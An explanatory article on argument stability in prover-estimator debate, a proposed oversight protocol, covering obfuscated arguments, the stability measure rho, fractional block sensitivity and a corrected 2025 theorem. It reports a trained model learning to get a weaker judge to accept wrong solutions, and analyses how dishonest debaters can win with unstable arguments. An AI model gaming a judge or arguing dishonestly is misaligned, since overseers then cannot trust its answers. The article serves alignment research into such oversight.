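# Argument stability in prover-estimator debate

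## What is prover-estimator debate, and where does stability come in?

Prover-estimator debate is a proposed method for training AI systems to give true answers to questions that are too large for a person to check. It uses two AI systems, which may be copies of one model. The prover answers the question and breaks the case for its answer into smaller claims. The estimator assigns a probability to each smaller claim, and a human judge settles one small claim at the end. Brown-Cohen and Irving introduced the method in *Prover-Estimator Debate* in June 2025. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues published a corrected version, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, in July 2026, after three of them found an error in the main theorem.

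In prover-estimator debate, a truthful prover provably earns a reward if its argument is stable. Roughly, an argument is stable if small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims it rests on cannot overturn the conclusion. Many correct arguments are unstable, including many mathematical proofs, where one wrong step can invalidate the result. The stability requirement therefore strongly affects which problems the method is useful for.

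### Debate as a way of training

Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding good outputs, so someone has to judge which outputs are good. Judging a large software change or a review of medical literature can take an expert days per training example, and the expert may still miss the flaw. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems debate each other instead. Both see a question and state an answer, then they take turns making short statements, and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One side's gain is the other's loss. The proposal relies on the hope that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, honesty is the best way to win, and the judge has to follow only the one line of dispute the debaters choose.

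In recursive debate, one debater splits a claim into subclaims, the opponent picks the subclaim it thinks is false, and the first debater splits that one, until the disputed claim is small enough for a human to judge. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes below a huge number. The first debater states the total and the count for the lower half, which fixes the count for the upper half by subtraction. If the total is wrong, at least one half is wrong, and the opponent says which. After enough halvings, the two sides disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. A decomposition (the tree of claims and subclaims) with q subclaims per claim and d levels has up to q<sup>d</sup> claims at the bottom. With q = 10 and d = 6, that is a million claims, but a debate reaches just one of them, in six steps.

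Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a more practical example. One AI system, the coder, writes a large pull request (a set of proposed changes to a program's code), and a second system reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coder defends the value by tracing the function through that input. The reviewer disputes one step of the trace, a call to an outside library, and says the library doesn't behave as the coder stated. The coder points to the documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version of the library. A person can quickly check which version it runs without understanding the pull request.

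Simple debates have already shown some benefit in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. Without an opponent, the model soon learned to get the judge to accept wrong solutions. With a critic arguing against each solution, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked about two percentage points higher. The critic needed a word limit because otherwise it won almost every debate through length alone. These debates consisted of a solution, a critique and in some runs a rebuttal, without splitting claims into a tree.

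### The obfuscated arguments problem

In the prime-counting debate, the opponent has to know which half of the count is wrong. Irving and colleagues ensured this in their theory by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported from debates between people that this assumption matters a great deal. A dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is flawed but in which neither can find the flaw, which is called the obfuscated arguments problem.

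Their simplest illustration comes from cryptography, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues give it in a form that fits recursive debate. Take a number x that is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that x is not prime, but nobody has published a fast way to find the two factors, and RSA encryption depends on that. The dishonest debater claims that x is prime. It divides the possible factors, up to the square root of x, into q intervals and makes q subclaims, each saying that one interval contains no factor. Exactly one of the two primes lies below the square root, so exactly one subclaim is false. Both debaters have run the quick test and know that one subclaim is false, but neither knows which. Whichever interval the honest debater picks, the dishonest debater divides it into q smaller ones and continues.

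If the opponent guesses at every level, it reaches the factor with probability 1/q<sup>d</sup>. In nearly every debate, then, the judge ends up checking a number that does not divide x, and the liar wins. The alternative is to check everything, but the 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this eliminates the saving that recursion was meant to bring.

If the judge threw out every argument in which one side alleges a flaw it cannot locate, it would throw out honest arguments too. Suppose the honest side shows that x is composite by proving that the quick test is reliable. The dishonest side can reply that some step of the proof must be wrong, though it cannot say which, just as the honest side does about the intervals. Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge might tell the two apart in this case, because a proof about a primality test is much easier to check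 than a search for factors, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is some evidence that it is correct. They found no such difference for a judge to use in the physics questions they studied.

One earlier approach was to give up recursion. In the protocol of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024), an honest debater can always win with a manageable amount of computation, but it has to write out the whole argument, down to steps a human could judge. For the pull request, this would mean documentation that answers every plausible criticism in advance.

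### How a round works

Prover-estimator debate is still recursive, but the opponent, an estimator called Bob in the literature, no longer has to locate the error. He gives probabilities for the subclaims and may spread his doubt over many of them. The prover, Alice, chooses which subclaim to examine next. Apart from a small reward at the start, she earns a reward only by predicting whether Bob's probabilities are too high or too low.

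A debate opens with Alice answering the question yes or no and Bob stating a probability for yes. A random draw then comes up yes with Bob's probability, and Alice receives the opening payment if the result matches her answer. The debate then moves down the decomposition one level at a time, examining at each level one claim to which Bob has already assigned a probability. In the corrected version, a round runs as follows.

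1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She breaks the claim into q subclaims. A rule that everyone knows in advance, such as "true if most of the subclaims are true", settles the claim once the subclaims have answers.
3. Bob gives his probabilities for the subclaims. He states a joint distribution, meaning a probability for every combination of true and false, so that he can express that certain subclaims stand or fall together.
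4. Bob's new probabilities imply, through the rule, a probability for the claim itself. If this comes out above his earlier figure and Alice said "too low", she gains the difference on average and Bob loses it. If she said "too high", she pays him. If she said "about right", neither pays. This is the consistency reward.
5. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round. Bob's marginal probability for it, that is, its overall probability whatever the others turn out to be, is now the figure under examination.

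In the last round, the claim is small enough for the judge to decide, and the judge's verdict replaces new probabilities. If Bob said 0.3 and the claim is true, an Alice who said "too low" gains 0.7. The stakes grow by a constant factor each round, so the human verdict counts the most.

Suppose Bob has assigned probability 0.4 to the claim that a function in Alice's pull request works, and Alice knows that it does. She says "too low" and offers five good tests as subclaims, with the function counted as working if a majority pass. If Bob now rates the tests truthfully, his ratings imply a probability of nearly 1 for the function, and Alice wins about 0.6 times that round's stake. If he lowers his ratings enough to imply 0.4 again, he must rate at least one test at 0.64 or lower. Alice picks that test, and Bob faces the same choice one level down at a higher stake.

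Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the pull request under the new rules in much the same way. Alice has to supply enough tests that Bob still finds it likely that the code works, even though he may doubt any single test. If she instead puts all the logic into one giant function, a case Brown-Cohen and Irving describe, it is probably full of bugs that neither she nor Bob can point to. Bob then gives her claims low probabilities, and she has no reliable way to show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

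The factoring trick fails for the same reason. Suppose Alice offers ten intervals, each equally likely to hold the factor. Bob gives a probability of 0.9 to each claim that an interval is empty, and in his joint distribution exactly one of the ten claims is false. That implies a probability of 0 for "x is prime", which matches his original answer, so Alice finds no inconsistency to exploit. The interval she picks is probably empty, in which case Bob is off by 0.1. One level further down, he says 0.99 and is off by 0.01. If Alice keeps saying "too low", she gains nothing on average, because she nearly always wins a tiny amount from the judge's verdict but loses almost the full stake on the rare occasion when she lands on the factor.

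### Two guarantees, and the one that needs stability

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a suitable argument earns a reward in this game (completeness) and that a dishonest prover does not earn one on average (soundness).

A suitable argument has to be stable, and its decomposition has to be A-provable, meaning that a single strategy within the prover's reach correctly answers the main question and every claim in the tree. The factoring intervals fail the second condition because nobody can say which of them is empty.

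The theorem measures stability by a number ρ (rho), which is small for stable arguments and large for unstable ones. If the decomposition meets both conditions, an honest Alice can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>, however much computing power Bob has. For soundness, take any strategy of Alice's at all. There is then a Bob against whom her average payoff is at most

P(Alice's answer is correct) / ρ<sup>d+1</sup> + η,

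where η is an error term that Bob can make as small as he likes by spending more computation. An Alice who answers correctly half the time gets at most about half of what an honest one can secure, and an Alice who always lies gets next to nothing.

Soundness holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) call this a much weaker condition than having one honest strategy that beats every opponent, and they expect it to make training harder and less stable. The compute Bob needs rises steeply with q, so each claim can have only a few subclaims. Bob must also have access to whatever Alice knows. In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving wrote that a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob has no defence against.

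Guan and Hou (2026) made the first attempt to train the two roles with language models. In *When Debate Fails*, they report that their agents adopted degenerate strategies instead of truthful ones. They used a model with about one billion parameters, and they did nothing to provide for stability except repeat the checks on the final claims. Their result is therefore weak evidence against the theorem, but it suggests that training may not find the equilibrium the theorem describes.

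Only the completeness half of the result assumes stability. The bound on a dishonest Alice holds for any decomposition, so an honest Bob can still defeat a false argument when stability fails. A true argument, however, can lose. If a conclusion needs a hundred subclaims to be true together, Bob can lower its probability to 0.4 while giving each subclaim 0.994. Even though all of Alice's claims are true, she can then show almost no error in any single estimate. She loses on average, and the true answer goes unrewarded. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this for the sake of safety, because their protocol cannot distinguish true arguments from false ones when both are unstable.

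People who loosely call a debate method "sound" usually want both soundness and completeness. A rule that gave Alice zero reward whatever she said would be technically sound but useless. Barnes made a related point in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She had always seen obfuscation as a completeness problem, since a protocol can be sound by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and the hard part is keeping the honest arguments that look the same. So she did not think the new protocol should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation threatens recursive methods, and Irving agreed. Jacob Pfau, another participant, expected it to be significant news to the many people who had not realised that only completeness was at risk.

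Alice needs only one stable decomposition, even if the same conclusion also has many unstable ones. She loses on average when she uses an unstable one, so training should push her towards the stable one. But she has to be able to find it, and it has to be A-provable as well as stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow that for some problems, every decomposition that the prover can find and that has answerable subclaims is unstable. The protocol then cannot reward the right answer, even when both debaters know it.

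## What exactly does the stability condition require?

Stability applies to one node of the decomposition at a time. A node is a claim together with the rule that determines its answer from the answers to its subclaims. Suppose every subclaim at a node is true, and the rule makes the claim true as well. An estimator who gives each subclaim a probability of 0.95 instead of 1 may then also give the claim a probability below 1, and stability limits how far below. In the corrected definition of July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a node ρ-stable if the claim is wrong with probability at most ρ times ε (epsilon) whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε.

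In symbols, let c be the list of correct answers to the q subclaims, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and let M be the rule. The estimator's beliefs are a probability distribution over all 2<sup>q</sup> possible lists of answers z. The node is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every such distribution,

P[z<sub>i</sub> ≠ c<sub>i</sub>] ≤ ε for all i  implies  P[M(z) ≠ M(c)] ≤ ρε.

A decomposition is ρ-stable if this condition holds at every node, so the most fragile node determines ρ for the whole tree. ρ limits how large the error on a conclusion can be relative to the errors on its subclaims. With ρ = 4, an estimator who is off by at most 0.05 on every subclaim can be off by at most 0.2 on the conclusion. Once the subclaim error ε reaches 1/ρ, the bound reaches 1 and no longer rules anything out.

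The condition limits only each subclaim's marginal probability of error, so the errors may be correlated in any way. Suppose a rule accepts a claim if at least two of its three subclaims are true, all three are true, and Bob gives each a probability of 0.9. If he treats the errors as independent, the conclusion has probability 0.972. If he thinks the subclaims are either all true or all false, it has probability 0.9. He can also suppose that errors occur only in pairs, with probability 0.05 for each of the three possible pairs. Each subclaim belongs to two pairs, so it still has probability 0.9, but any pair of errors defeats the conclusion, whose probability falls to 0.85. No other correlation makes it lower, so ρ = 0.15/0.1 = 1.5.

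Bob chooses the joint distribution, while Alice can contest only one marginal probability, so the definition has to cover the worst arrangement. An argument that withstands independent random errors can therefore still be unstable.

### The value of ρ for common rules

A conjunctive argument combines its subclaims with a logical AND, so its conclusion holds only if every subclaim is true. If all q subclaims are true, Bob can suppose that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He is then off by only 1/q on each subclaim, but he treats the conclusion as certainly false, so ρ is at least q. It is also at most q, because the chance that at least one subclaim is wrong cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances, which is at most qε. Bob can therefore defeat an argument from a hundred true subclaims while misjudging each by only 1/100.

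An OR claim is true if at least one of its subclaims is true. Bob's errors can make a true OR evaluate to false only if he is wrong about every true subclaim. This happens with probability at most ε, because he is wrong about any particular one with probability at most ε. So ρ = 1, whether one subclaim is true or all of them are.

These values apply when the conclusion is true, and they swap when it is false. A false AND has ρ = 1 because the errors have to turn every false subclaim true, and a false OR has ρ = q because one false subclaim mistaken for true is enough to change the answer. So ρ depends on the correct answers as well as on the rule. Suppose a program is free of bugs if each of its 200 functions is. A correct argument that it has no bugs then has ρ = 200, while a correct argument that it has a bug has ρ = 1.

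Stability does not guarantee that anyone can find the answers, as the factoring example shows. An honest debater who uses the liar's ten intervals to deny that x is prime has an argument with ρ = 1, the highest possible stability. Exactly one of the ten claims "this interval contains no factor" is false, and anyone who is wrong about the conclusion must also be wrong about that claim. The argument fails only because it is not A-provable.

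Between AND and OR lies the majority vote. Suppose a fraction f of the q subclaims is true, with f above one half, and the claim is true if more than half of them are. To overturn it, errors must turn about (f − ½)q true subclaims false. Bob does best to spread these errors evenly over all fq true subclaims, so that each is wrong with probability (f − ½)/f. Mistakes about the false subclaims do not help him, because they only add votes for the claim. This gives

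ρ ≈ f / (f − ½).

If each of the fq true subclaims is wrong with probability at most ε, the average number of errors among them is at most εfq. Overturning a verdict requires at least (f − ½)q errors, so the verdict can be overturned in at most a share εf/(f − ½) of cases.

The table works this out for a vote among 300 subclaims, with a tie counting as no majority.

| Share of subclaims true (f) | True subclaims | Errors needed to overturn the vote | ρ | Error per subclaim that can make the conclusion certainly wrong (1/ρ) |
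|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 150 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 270 | 120 | 2.25 | 0.44 |
| 2/3 | 200 | 50 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 0.55 | 165 | 15 | 11 | 0.09 |
| 0.51 | 153 | 3 | 51 | 0.02 |

Even a unanimous vote has ρ = 2, which is worse than an OR. For a given share of true subclaims, the number of subclaims hardly affects ρ: a two-thirds majority has ρ close to 4 whether 90 or 9,000 subclaims take part. In very small votes, rounding does affect ρ. When a function passes all five of Alice's tests, it takes three errors to overturn the result, so ρ = 5/3. An error of 0.6 on the function therefore requires an error of at least 0.6 ÷ 5/3 = 0.36 on some test, which is why Bob had to rate one of the tests at 0.64 or lower.

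Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the condition with the research literature on a drug, where a two-thirds majority gives ρ = 4. Suppose that 90 papers bear on whether the drug works, that 60 of them are sound and favourable, and that the drug counts as effective if more than half of the 90 are. To deny that it works, Bob has to suppose that 15 of the 60 favourable papers are wrong. Even if he spreads this doubt evenly, he gives each of the 60 a probability of 0.75 when the correct figure is 1, so Alice can pick any of them and show that he is off by 0.25. If he only lowers the drug's probability of working to 0.4, he still has to be off by 0.15 on at least one paper.

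A majority vote becomes much less stable as the margin narrows. Li and colleagues consider a claim that 50 out of 99 papers support. A mistake about any of those 50 reverses the majority, while a mistake about any of the other 49 does not, so ρ = 50, the same as for an AND of the 50 papers. This is a knife-edge argument, meaning that tiny changes in the subclaims' probabilities can overturn its conclusion. The same majority rule gave ρ = 4 with two-thirds support, so an argument's form alone doesn't determine how stable it is.

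A node may also combine several rules. Suppose a regulator approves a drug if most efficacy studies and most safety studies favour it, and each vote stands at two-thirds in favour. Bob can defeat the conclusion through either group of studies. With an error of ε on every study, he can suppose that the efficacy and safety votes each fail with probability 4ε, but never together. So ρ is 4 + 4 = 8. If either vote were enough for approval, Bob would have to defeat both, and ρ would stay at 4.

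### Why ρ is never below 1

No rule in these examples has ρ below 1, and no rule can if its subclaims can affect its conclusion. Suppose some set of errors, however large, would change the conclusion. Bob can believe that with probability ε all these errors occur together, and that otherwise none occurs. He is then off by at most ε on each subclaim and by exactly ε on the conclusion, so ρ is at least 1. If a node's subclaims cannot affect its conclusion, ρ = 0, but then the node contains no argument.

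More evidence therefore never guarantees that the conclusion is more certain than the individual pieces of evidence. Even if a thousand papers agree, Bob can still say there is a 0.1 probability that the whole field has made the same mistake. In the best case, where ρ = 1, his doubt about the subclaims carries over to the conclusion without growing.

### Fractional block sensitivity

Brown-Cohen and colleagues observe that the smallest valid ρ at a node equals the fractional block sensitivity of the node's rule. The rule is a Boolean function, which takes a list of true-or-false inputs and returns true or false. Fractional block sensitivity is a tool from query complexity, the study of how many inputs an algorithm has to read before it can be sure of a function's output. Tal and, independently, Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan introduced the measure in 2013. *On Fractional Block Sensitivity* (Kulkarni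 and Tal, 2016) relates it to other measures of a function's complexity.

A block is a set of inputs, here a set of subclaims. It is sensitive if reversing all the answers in it at once changes the conclusion. The ordinary block sensitivity of a function at a given list of answers is the largest number of sensitive blocks that share no subclaim. For the vote among three true subclaims, it is 1, because any two pairs overlap. The fractional version allows overlapping blocks but makes them share. Each sensitive block B receives a weight w<sub>B</sub> of zero or more, and the weights of all the blocks that contain a given subclaim may add up to at most 1:

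maximise Σ w<sub>B</sub>  subject to  Σ<sub>B containing i</sub> w<sub>B</sub> ≤ 1 for every subclaim i.

With three subclaims, each of the three pairs can have weight ½. Each subclaim is in two pairs, so its weights total 1. The weights of the three pairs sum to 1.5, the same ρ as before.

The two numbers agree because the weights are Bob's error distribution in other units. Multiply every weight by ε and read the result as the probability that Bob's errors fall on exactly that block. The limit of 1 per subclaim becomes a limit of ε on each subclaim's chance of being wrong. The total weight, multiplied by ε, becomes the chance that the conclusion is wrong. The translation also runs backwards: divide any distribution of Bob's errors by ε, ignore the sets of errors that leave the conclusion intact, and the result is a valid set of weights. So the largest total weight is also the largest factor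 by which Bob can multiply his error. (For a large ε the product could exceed 1, which no probability can, but a small enough ε always attains the full factor.)

When all the subclaims have the same answer and the rule treats them alike, ρ is q divided by the size of the smallest block that changes the output. Kulkarni and Tal get this total by spreading the weight evenly over all rearranged copies of that block, and no other weighting gives a larger total for these simple rules. For example, one error changes the output of an AND of q true subclaims, so ρ = q. Changing the result of a unanimous majority vote takes about q/2 errors, so ρ is about 2.

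For less regular arguments, an inequality that Kulkarni and Tal state gives a rough range for ρ. The lower bound is the largest number of sets of errors that each overturn the conclusion and have no subclaim in common. The upper bound is the size of the smallest certificate, a group of subclaims whose answers settle the conclusion whatever the others turn out to be. This range can be wide. If a claim needs 50 of 99 papers in its favour and all 99 are favourable, any 50 of them settle it, so the upper bound is 50. The lower bound is 1, because any two sets of errors that each overturn the vote overlap. The true value is 99/50, or just under 2. The upper bound is the number of papers someone would have to check to be certain of the conclusion. ρ is much smaller here because overturning the vote takes at least 50 errors, and a few random checks would probably find one.

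### Drawing one subclaim at random

Linear programming, the branch of mathematics that deals with maximising a sum under limits like these, pairs each such problem with a second one, its dual, that has the same optimal value. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the pair as packing and hitting. The packing problem fits as much weight as possible onto the sensitive blocks. The hitting problem puts weights t<sub>i</sub> on the subclaims instead, so that every sensitive block contains a total of at least 1, and looks for the smallest total that achieves this:

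minimise Σ t<sub>i</sub>  subject to  Σ<sub>i in B</sub> t<sub>i</sub> ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B.

The minimum is again ρ. *Certification complexity of Boolean functions* (2026) credits Tal with proving that the two quantities agree at every input, not only in the worst case. In a debate, ρ can therefore be calculated for a particular argument's actual answers.

To check an argument, Li and colleagues draw a subclaim at random, with probability equal to its weight t<sub>i</sub> divided by the total weight, ρ. The weights in every sensitive block sum to at least 1, so the draw lands in any given block with probability at least 1/ρ. If Alice answers all the subclaims and her conclusion is wrong, her wrong answers form a sensitive block, since correcting all of them would change the conclusion. One random draw therefore finds a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ, even if the person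 drawing doesn't know where the mistakes are.

For an AND of q subclaims that Alice says are all true, the best weights are equal, and a draw catches a single false subclaim with probability 1/q. For an OR, all the weight can go on one subclaim that she calls true, because if the OR is false, so is that subclaim. Li and colleagues work through the majority case with a claim that Alice says two-thirds of the literature supports. If the claim is false, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers as favourable. A random draw from the papers she calls favourable then finds a misdescribed one with probability (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4. Three independent draws find at least one with probability 37/64, or about 58%. For an AND of a hundred subclaims with one false, it takes fifty checks of different subclaims to have an even chance of finding the false one.

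The draws and the error distributions also bound ρ from opposite sides, which makes a value easy to check. ρ is at least 4 if some distribution of errors multiplies Bob's error by 4, and at most 4 if some way of drawing subclaims hits every sensitive block with probability at least ¼. But proving either bound requires knowing the rule and the correct answers, or at least the answers Alice claims.

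### The definition of June 2025 and its error

The first version of the paper used a different condition, and some commentary still refers to it. In the 2025 protocol, Bob gave his probabilities one subclaim at a time. After he gave a probability for the first subclaim, a random draw settled it as true or false with that probability. He then gave a probability for the second subclaim conditional on that result, and continued down the list, with each probability conditional on all the earlier results. When Alice picked a subclaim, the next round examined the conditional probability Bob had given it in that sequence.

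Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined stability through conditional probabilities. A node is (ε, ρ)-stable if the conclusion's probability changes by less than ρε whenever the probability of each subclaim, conditional on every possible sequence of earlier results, is off by less than ε. The definition fixes one value of ε and requires ρ to be below 1, so errors must shrink as they move up the tree. The main theorem uses ρ = ½. In their summary from the same month, Brown-Cohen and Irving gave an example in which Bob believes each subclaim with 90% probability and should therefore believe the main claim with, say, 95%.

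The vote among three true subclaims meets that standard under the old definition. If Bob must give each subclaim at least 0.9 whatever the earlier results were, his errors can lower the conclusion's probability no more than independent errors could, so it is at least 0.972. An AND fails even with two subclaims. So does any node where a single subclaim is decisive, because an error of almost ε on that subclaim alone moves the conclusion by almost ε, more than the permitted ε/2. In a comment on the summary, Barnes called the definition "pretty strong" and pointed out that it excluded every argument in which errors can accumulate, including conjunctive arguments and proofs that need every step to be correct. A theorem in the 2025 paper showed that majority votes over enough independent evidence could satisfy it.

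Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun and Lijie Chen found and repaired the error in the main theorem and joined the paper as co-authors. The following account of the error is a reconstruction from the two definitions and the 2025 protocol and proof, not the co-authors' own explanation.

Suppose a node has nine true subclaims, a majority rule and ε = 0.1, and Bob believes that the subclaims are all true with probability 0.9 and all false with probability 0.1. His marginal probability for each subclaim is 0.9, so he is off by only 0.1 on each. When he estimates them in sequence, he gives the first subclaim 0.9. If the draw makes it true, he gives the other eight a probability of 1, and if the draw makes it false, he gives them 0, which is completely wrong because all eight are true. The old definition considered only estimators who stay within ε after every possible sequence, so it excluded Bob. Against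 the estimators it did consider, the vote fails with a probability of less than 0.1%, so the node counts as very stable. With Bob's estimates, it fails with probability 10%, which is twice what ρ = ½ allows.

The 2025 proof relied on the bound holding for estimators like him. In it, an honest Alice looked for the largest error among Bob's probabilities. If she found none above ε, the proof used stability to infer that the conclusion was off by at most ε/2. But Alice sees only the probabilities along the sequence that the draws produce. In nine debates out of ten she sees 0.9 followed by eight 1s, and no error above 0.1. Bob's large errors lie in a sequence that did not occur, and the definition requires closeness there too. So Alice's failure to find a large error does not justify the inference.

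Conditional probabilities also seem to have given a dishonest Alice a way to gain. In the example of Alice's ten intervals, Bob answers that exactly one of her ten claims is false, and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Suppose Alice always picks the tenth interval, and the judge's verdict comes next. With probability 0.1, the draws have made the first nine claims true. Consistency then forces Bob to give the tenth a probability of 0, although it is true nine times out of ten. Alice says "too low" and gains 0.9 on average. With probability 0.9, the draws have already made an earlier claim false, so Bob gives the tenth a probability of 1. Alice says "too high" and gains 0.1 on average. She can therefore expect 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 of the final stake for a false argument whose flaw she cannot locate.

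Bob could avoid this loss by giving every interval 0.9 whatever the earlier draws were. But this implies a probability of 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.35, that all ten are empty. He has already given that claim a probability of 0, so Alice can exploit the inconsistency. No compromise avoids both losses, because giving 0.9 in every sequence that can occur always implies 0.35. If the debate examines marginal probabilities instead, Bob can avoid both losses, because he can give each claim 0.9 and still give 0 to all ten being empty.

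On this reconstruction, the protocol has to examine marginal probabilities to protect an honest Bob. As a result, an honest Alice has to face a Bob whose errors all occur together. The definition of stability must cover this Bob, so ρ is at least 1 and no argument can meet the old requirement of ½.

The correction also turned a pass-or-fail test into a scale. Under the old definition, the stakes grew in each round by a factor of 4/(ε(1 − ρ)), which is 80 for ε = 0.1 and ρ = ½, and arguments that failed the test had no guarantee. In the corrected protocol, the stakes grow by a factor of ρ, and the designers choose how large a ρ to allow. Barnes's objection about conjunctive arguments is therefore weaker, though it still applies. An AND of two true subclaims, which failed the 2025 test, now has ρ = 2, the same as a unanimous vote among 300. An AND of a hundred is also admissible, with ρ = 100,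 but an honest prover's guaranteed payoff shrinks as ρ grows.

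## What goes wrong in a debate when the argument is unstable?

When an argument is unstable, Bob can deny a true conclusion while staying close to the truth on every subclaim, so there is no large error that Alice can be rewarded for pointing out.

Suppose Alice correctly claims that a program has no bugs, and argues that none of its 100 functions has one. The designers have set the protocol for ρ = 4, so the stakes quadruple at each stage. Alice splits the claim only once, so there are three payments: an opening payment of 1/16, a consistency reward with a stake of 1/4, and the judge's verdict with a stake of 1. An honest Bob gives every claim a probability of 1, and Alice earns only the opening payment, 0.0625.

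A dishonest Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0, so Alice loses the opening reward. He then supposes that exactly one function has a bug and that each is equally likely to have it. He gives each function a 0.99 probability of having no bug. His joint distribution implies a probability of 0 for the main claim, which matches his first estimate, so Alice gains nothing from the consistency check. She picks a function, says that 0.99 is too low, and wins 0.01 when the judge finds no bug, which is less than a sixth of what she would have won against an honest Bob.

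A second level makes Bob's penalty for lying even smaller. If each function's correctness depends on 100 lines of code, Bob says there is a 0.01 chance that exactly one line of the chosen function is wrong, and gives each line a 0.9999 probability of being correct. Alice now wins 0.0001. In general, over d levels his error shrinks to about 1/q<sup>d</sup>, and Alice can win only that much from the judge.

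The payments look almost the same as when an honest Bob answers the factoring trick, because in both cases nearly every debate ends with the judge confirming a true subclaim.

Bob can tell an even more damaging lie if Alice always says "too low" about true claims. He starts with the correct probability of 1, so she gains 0.0625. Then he gives each function 0.99, again claiming that there is exactly one bug somewhere, which drops the implied probability of the main claim to 0. Alice loses 0.25 for saying "too low", gains 0.01 from the judge, and ends the debate at −0.1775. She could have said "about right" instead, but if Bob expects that, he can deny the conclusion, tell the truth about every function, and receive no penalty for the contradiction.

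### Why the lie fails against a stable argument

If the argument is ρ-stable, Bob's error can shrink by at most a factor of ρ from a claim to its worst subclaim, unless he contradicts himself and is penalized for it. The stakes grow by the same factor, which cancels any benefit he gets from making his errors smaller.

In their completeness proof, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give Alice a simple strategy of answering truthfully and using the stable decomposition. She says Bob's probability is too low for every true claim and too high for every false one, and always picks the subclaim where his marginal probability is furthest from the truth.

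The table shows her debating a true claim with two levels of subclaims, where every node has ρ = 4. The stakes are 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1. Bob first gives the claim probability 0. To stay consistent, he must then misjudge some subclaim by at least 1/4, and one of that subclaim's own subclaims by at least 1/16.

| When Bob tells the truth | Opening payment | First round | Second round | Judge's verdict | Alice's total |
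|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 1/64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/64 |
| From the first round | 0 | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 1/16 |
| From the second round | 0 | 0 | 1/16 | 0 | 1/16 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

Bob avoids losing 1/64 by denying the claim but later loses 1/16, no matter when he gives up the lie. Replacing the stable nodes with ANDs of 100 true subclaims would make the total in the last row 0.0001.

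The general proof adds up what Bob can gain at each stage compared with being honest. Number the levels from the bottom. Let ε<sub>k</sub> be his largest error on the subclaims at level k, let ε<sub>d+1</sub> be his error on the main question, and let r = 1/ρ. Then he gains

- r<sup>d+1</sup>ε<sub>d+1</sub> on the opening payment
- at most r<sup>k</sup>(ρε<sub>k</sub> − ε<sub>k+1</sub>) in the round at level k, for k from d down to 1
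- −ε<sub>1</sub> from the judge's verdict.

Stability enters in the second line. Bob's new probabilities can be wrong about the claim by at most ρε<sub>k</sub>, while his old probability was wrong by ε<sub>k+1</sub>, and Alice collects the difference. Because rρ = 1, the line equals r<sup>k−1</sup>ε<sub>k</sub> − r<sup>k</sup>ε<sub>k+1</sub>. The first part of each round's term then cancels the second part of the next round's, the judge's −ε<sub>1</sub> cancels the last one left over, and the sum is

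−(r<sup>d</sup> − r<sup>d+1</sup>) ε<sub>d+1</sub>.

This sum is never positive, so Bob cannot make Alice earn less than the r<sup>d+1</sup> she earns from an honest opponent. (The printed proof mistakenly has +ε<sub>0</sub> for the judge's verdict; the terms cancel only with −ε<sub>1</sub>.) At ρ = 1 the sum is zero, so a lie hurts neither Bob nor Alice.

If an argument is unstable, so that its nodes' actual sensitivity σ is larger than the ρ for which the designers set the stakes, then by the same sum Bob can gain up to r<sup>k</sup>(σ − ρ)ε<sub>k</sub> more at each level. For the hundred functions this is ¼ × 96 × 0.01 = 0.24, which is how far he pushed Alice down, from 0.0625 to −0.1775.

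The guarantee allows for some questions to lack a suitable argument. If A-provability and stability each fail on at most a fraction γ of the questions, the payoff is secure on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of them.

### How Bob holds down a liar without finding the flaw

When Alice lies, Bob has to limit her payoff even if he cannot tell where her argument fails. The soundness proof uses an idea from research on prediction. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) asked what it means for a program to state one patient's probability of surviving five years, given that the patient will either survive or not. They proposed comparing two sets of many patients' files, one with the real outcomes attached and the other with random outcomes drawn using the program's probabilities. The predictions pass if no test from a chosen class can tell the two sets apart by more than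 a small margin.

For example, half of the patients may be certain to survive and the other half certain to die, but no feasible computation can tell the two groups apart. A program that gives every patient a probability of ½ then passes, and Dwork and colleagues call this the best computationally feasible understanding of the situation. Bob likewise can't tell the ten intervals apart, so he gives each a probability of 0.9.

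In the debate, the tests consist of anything that a small computation can work out with a few calls to Alice. Let h(x) be Bob's distribution over the answers to the subclaims in situation x. His probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth if every such test f satisfies

| E[f(x, z, h(x))] for true answers z − E[f(x, z, h(x))] for z drawn from h(x) | < δ,

where E is the average over the questions.

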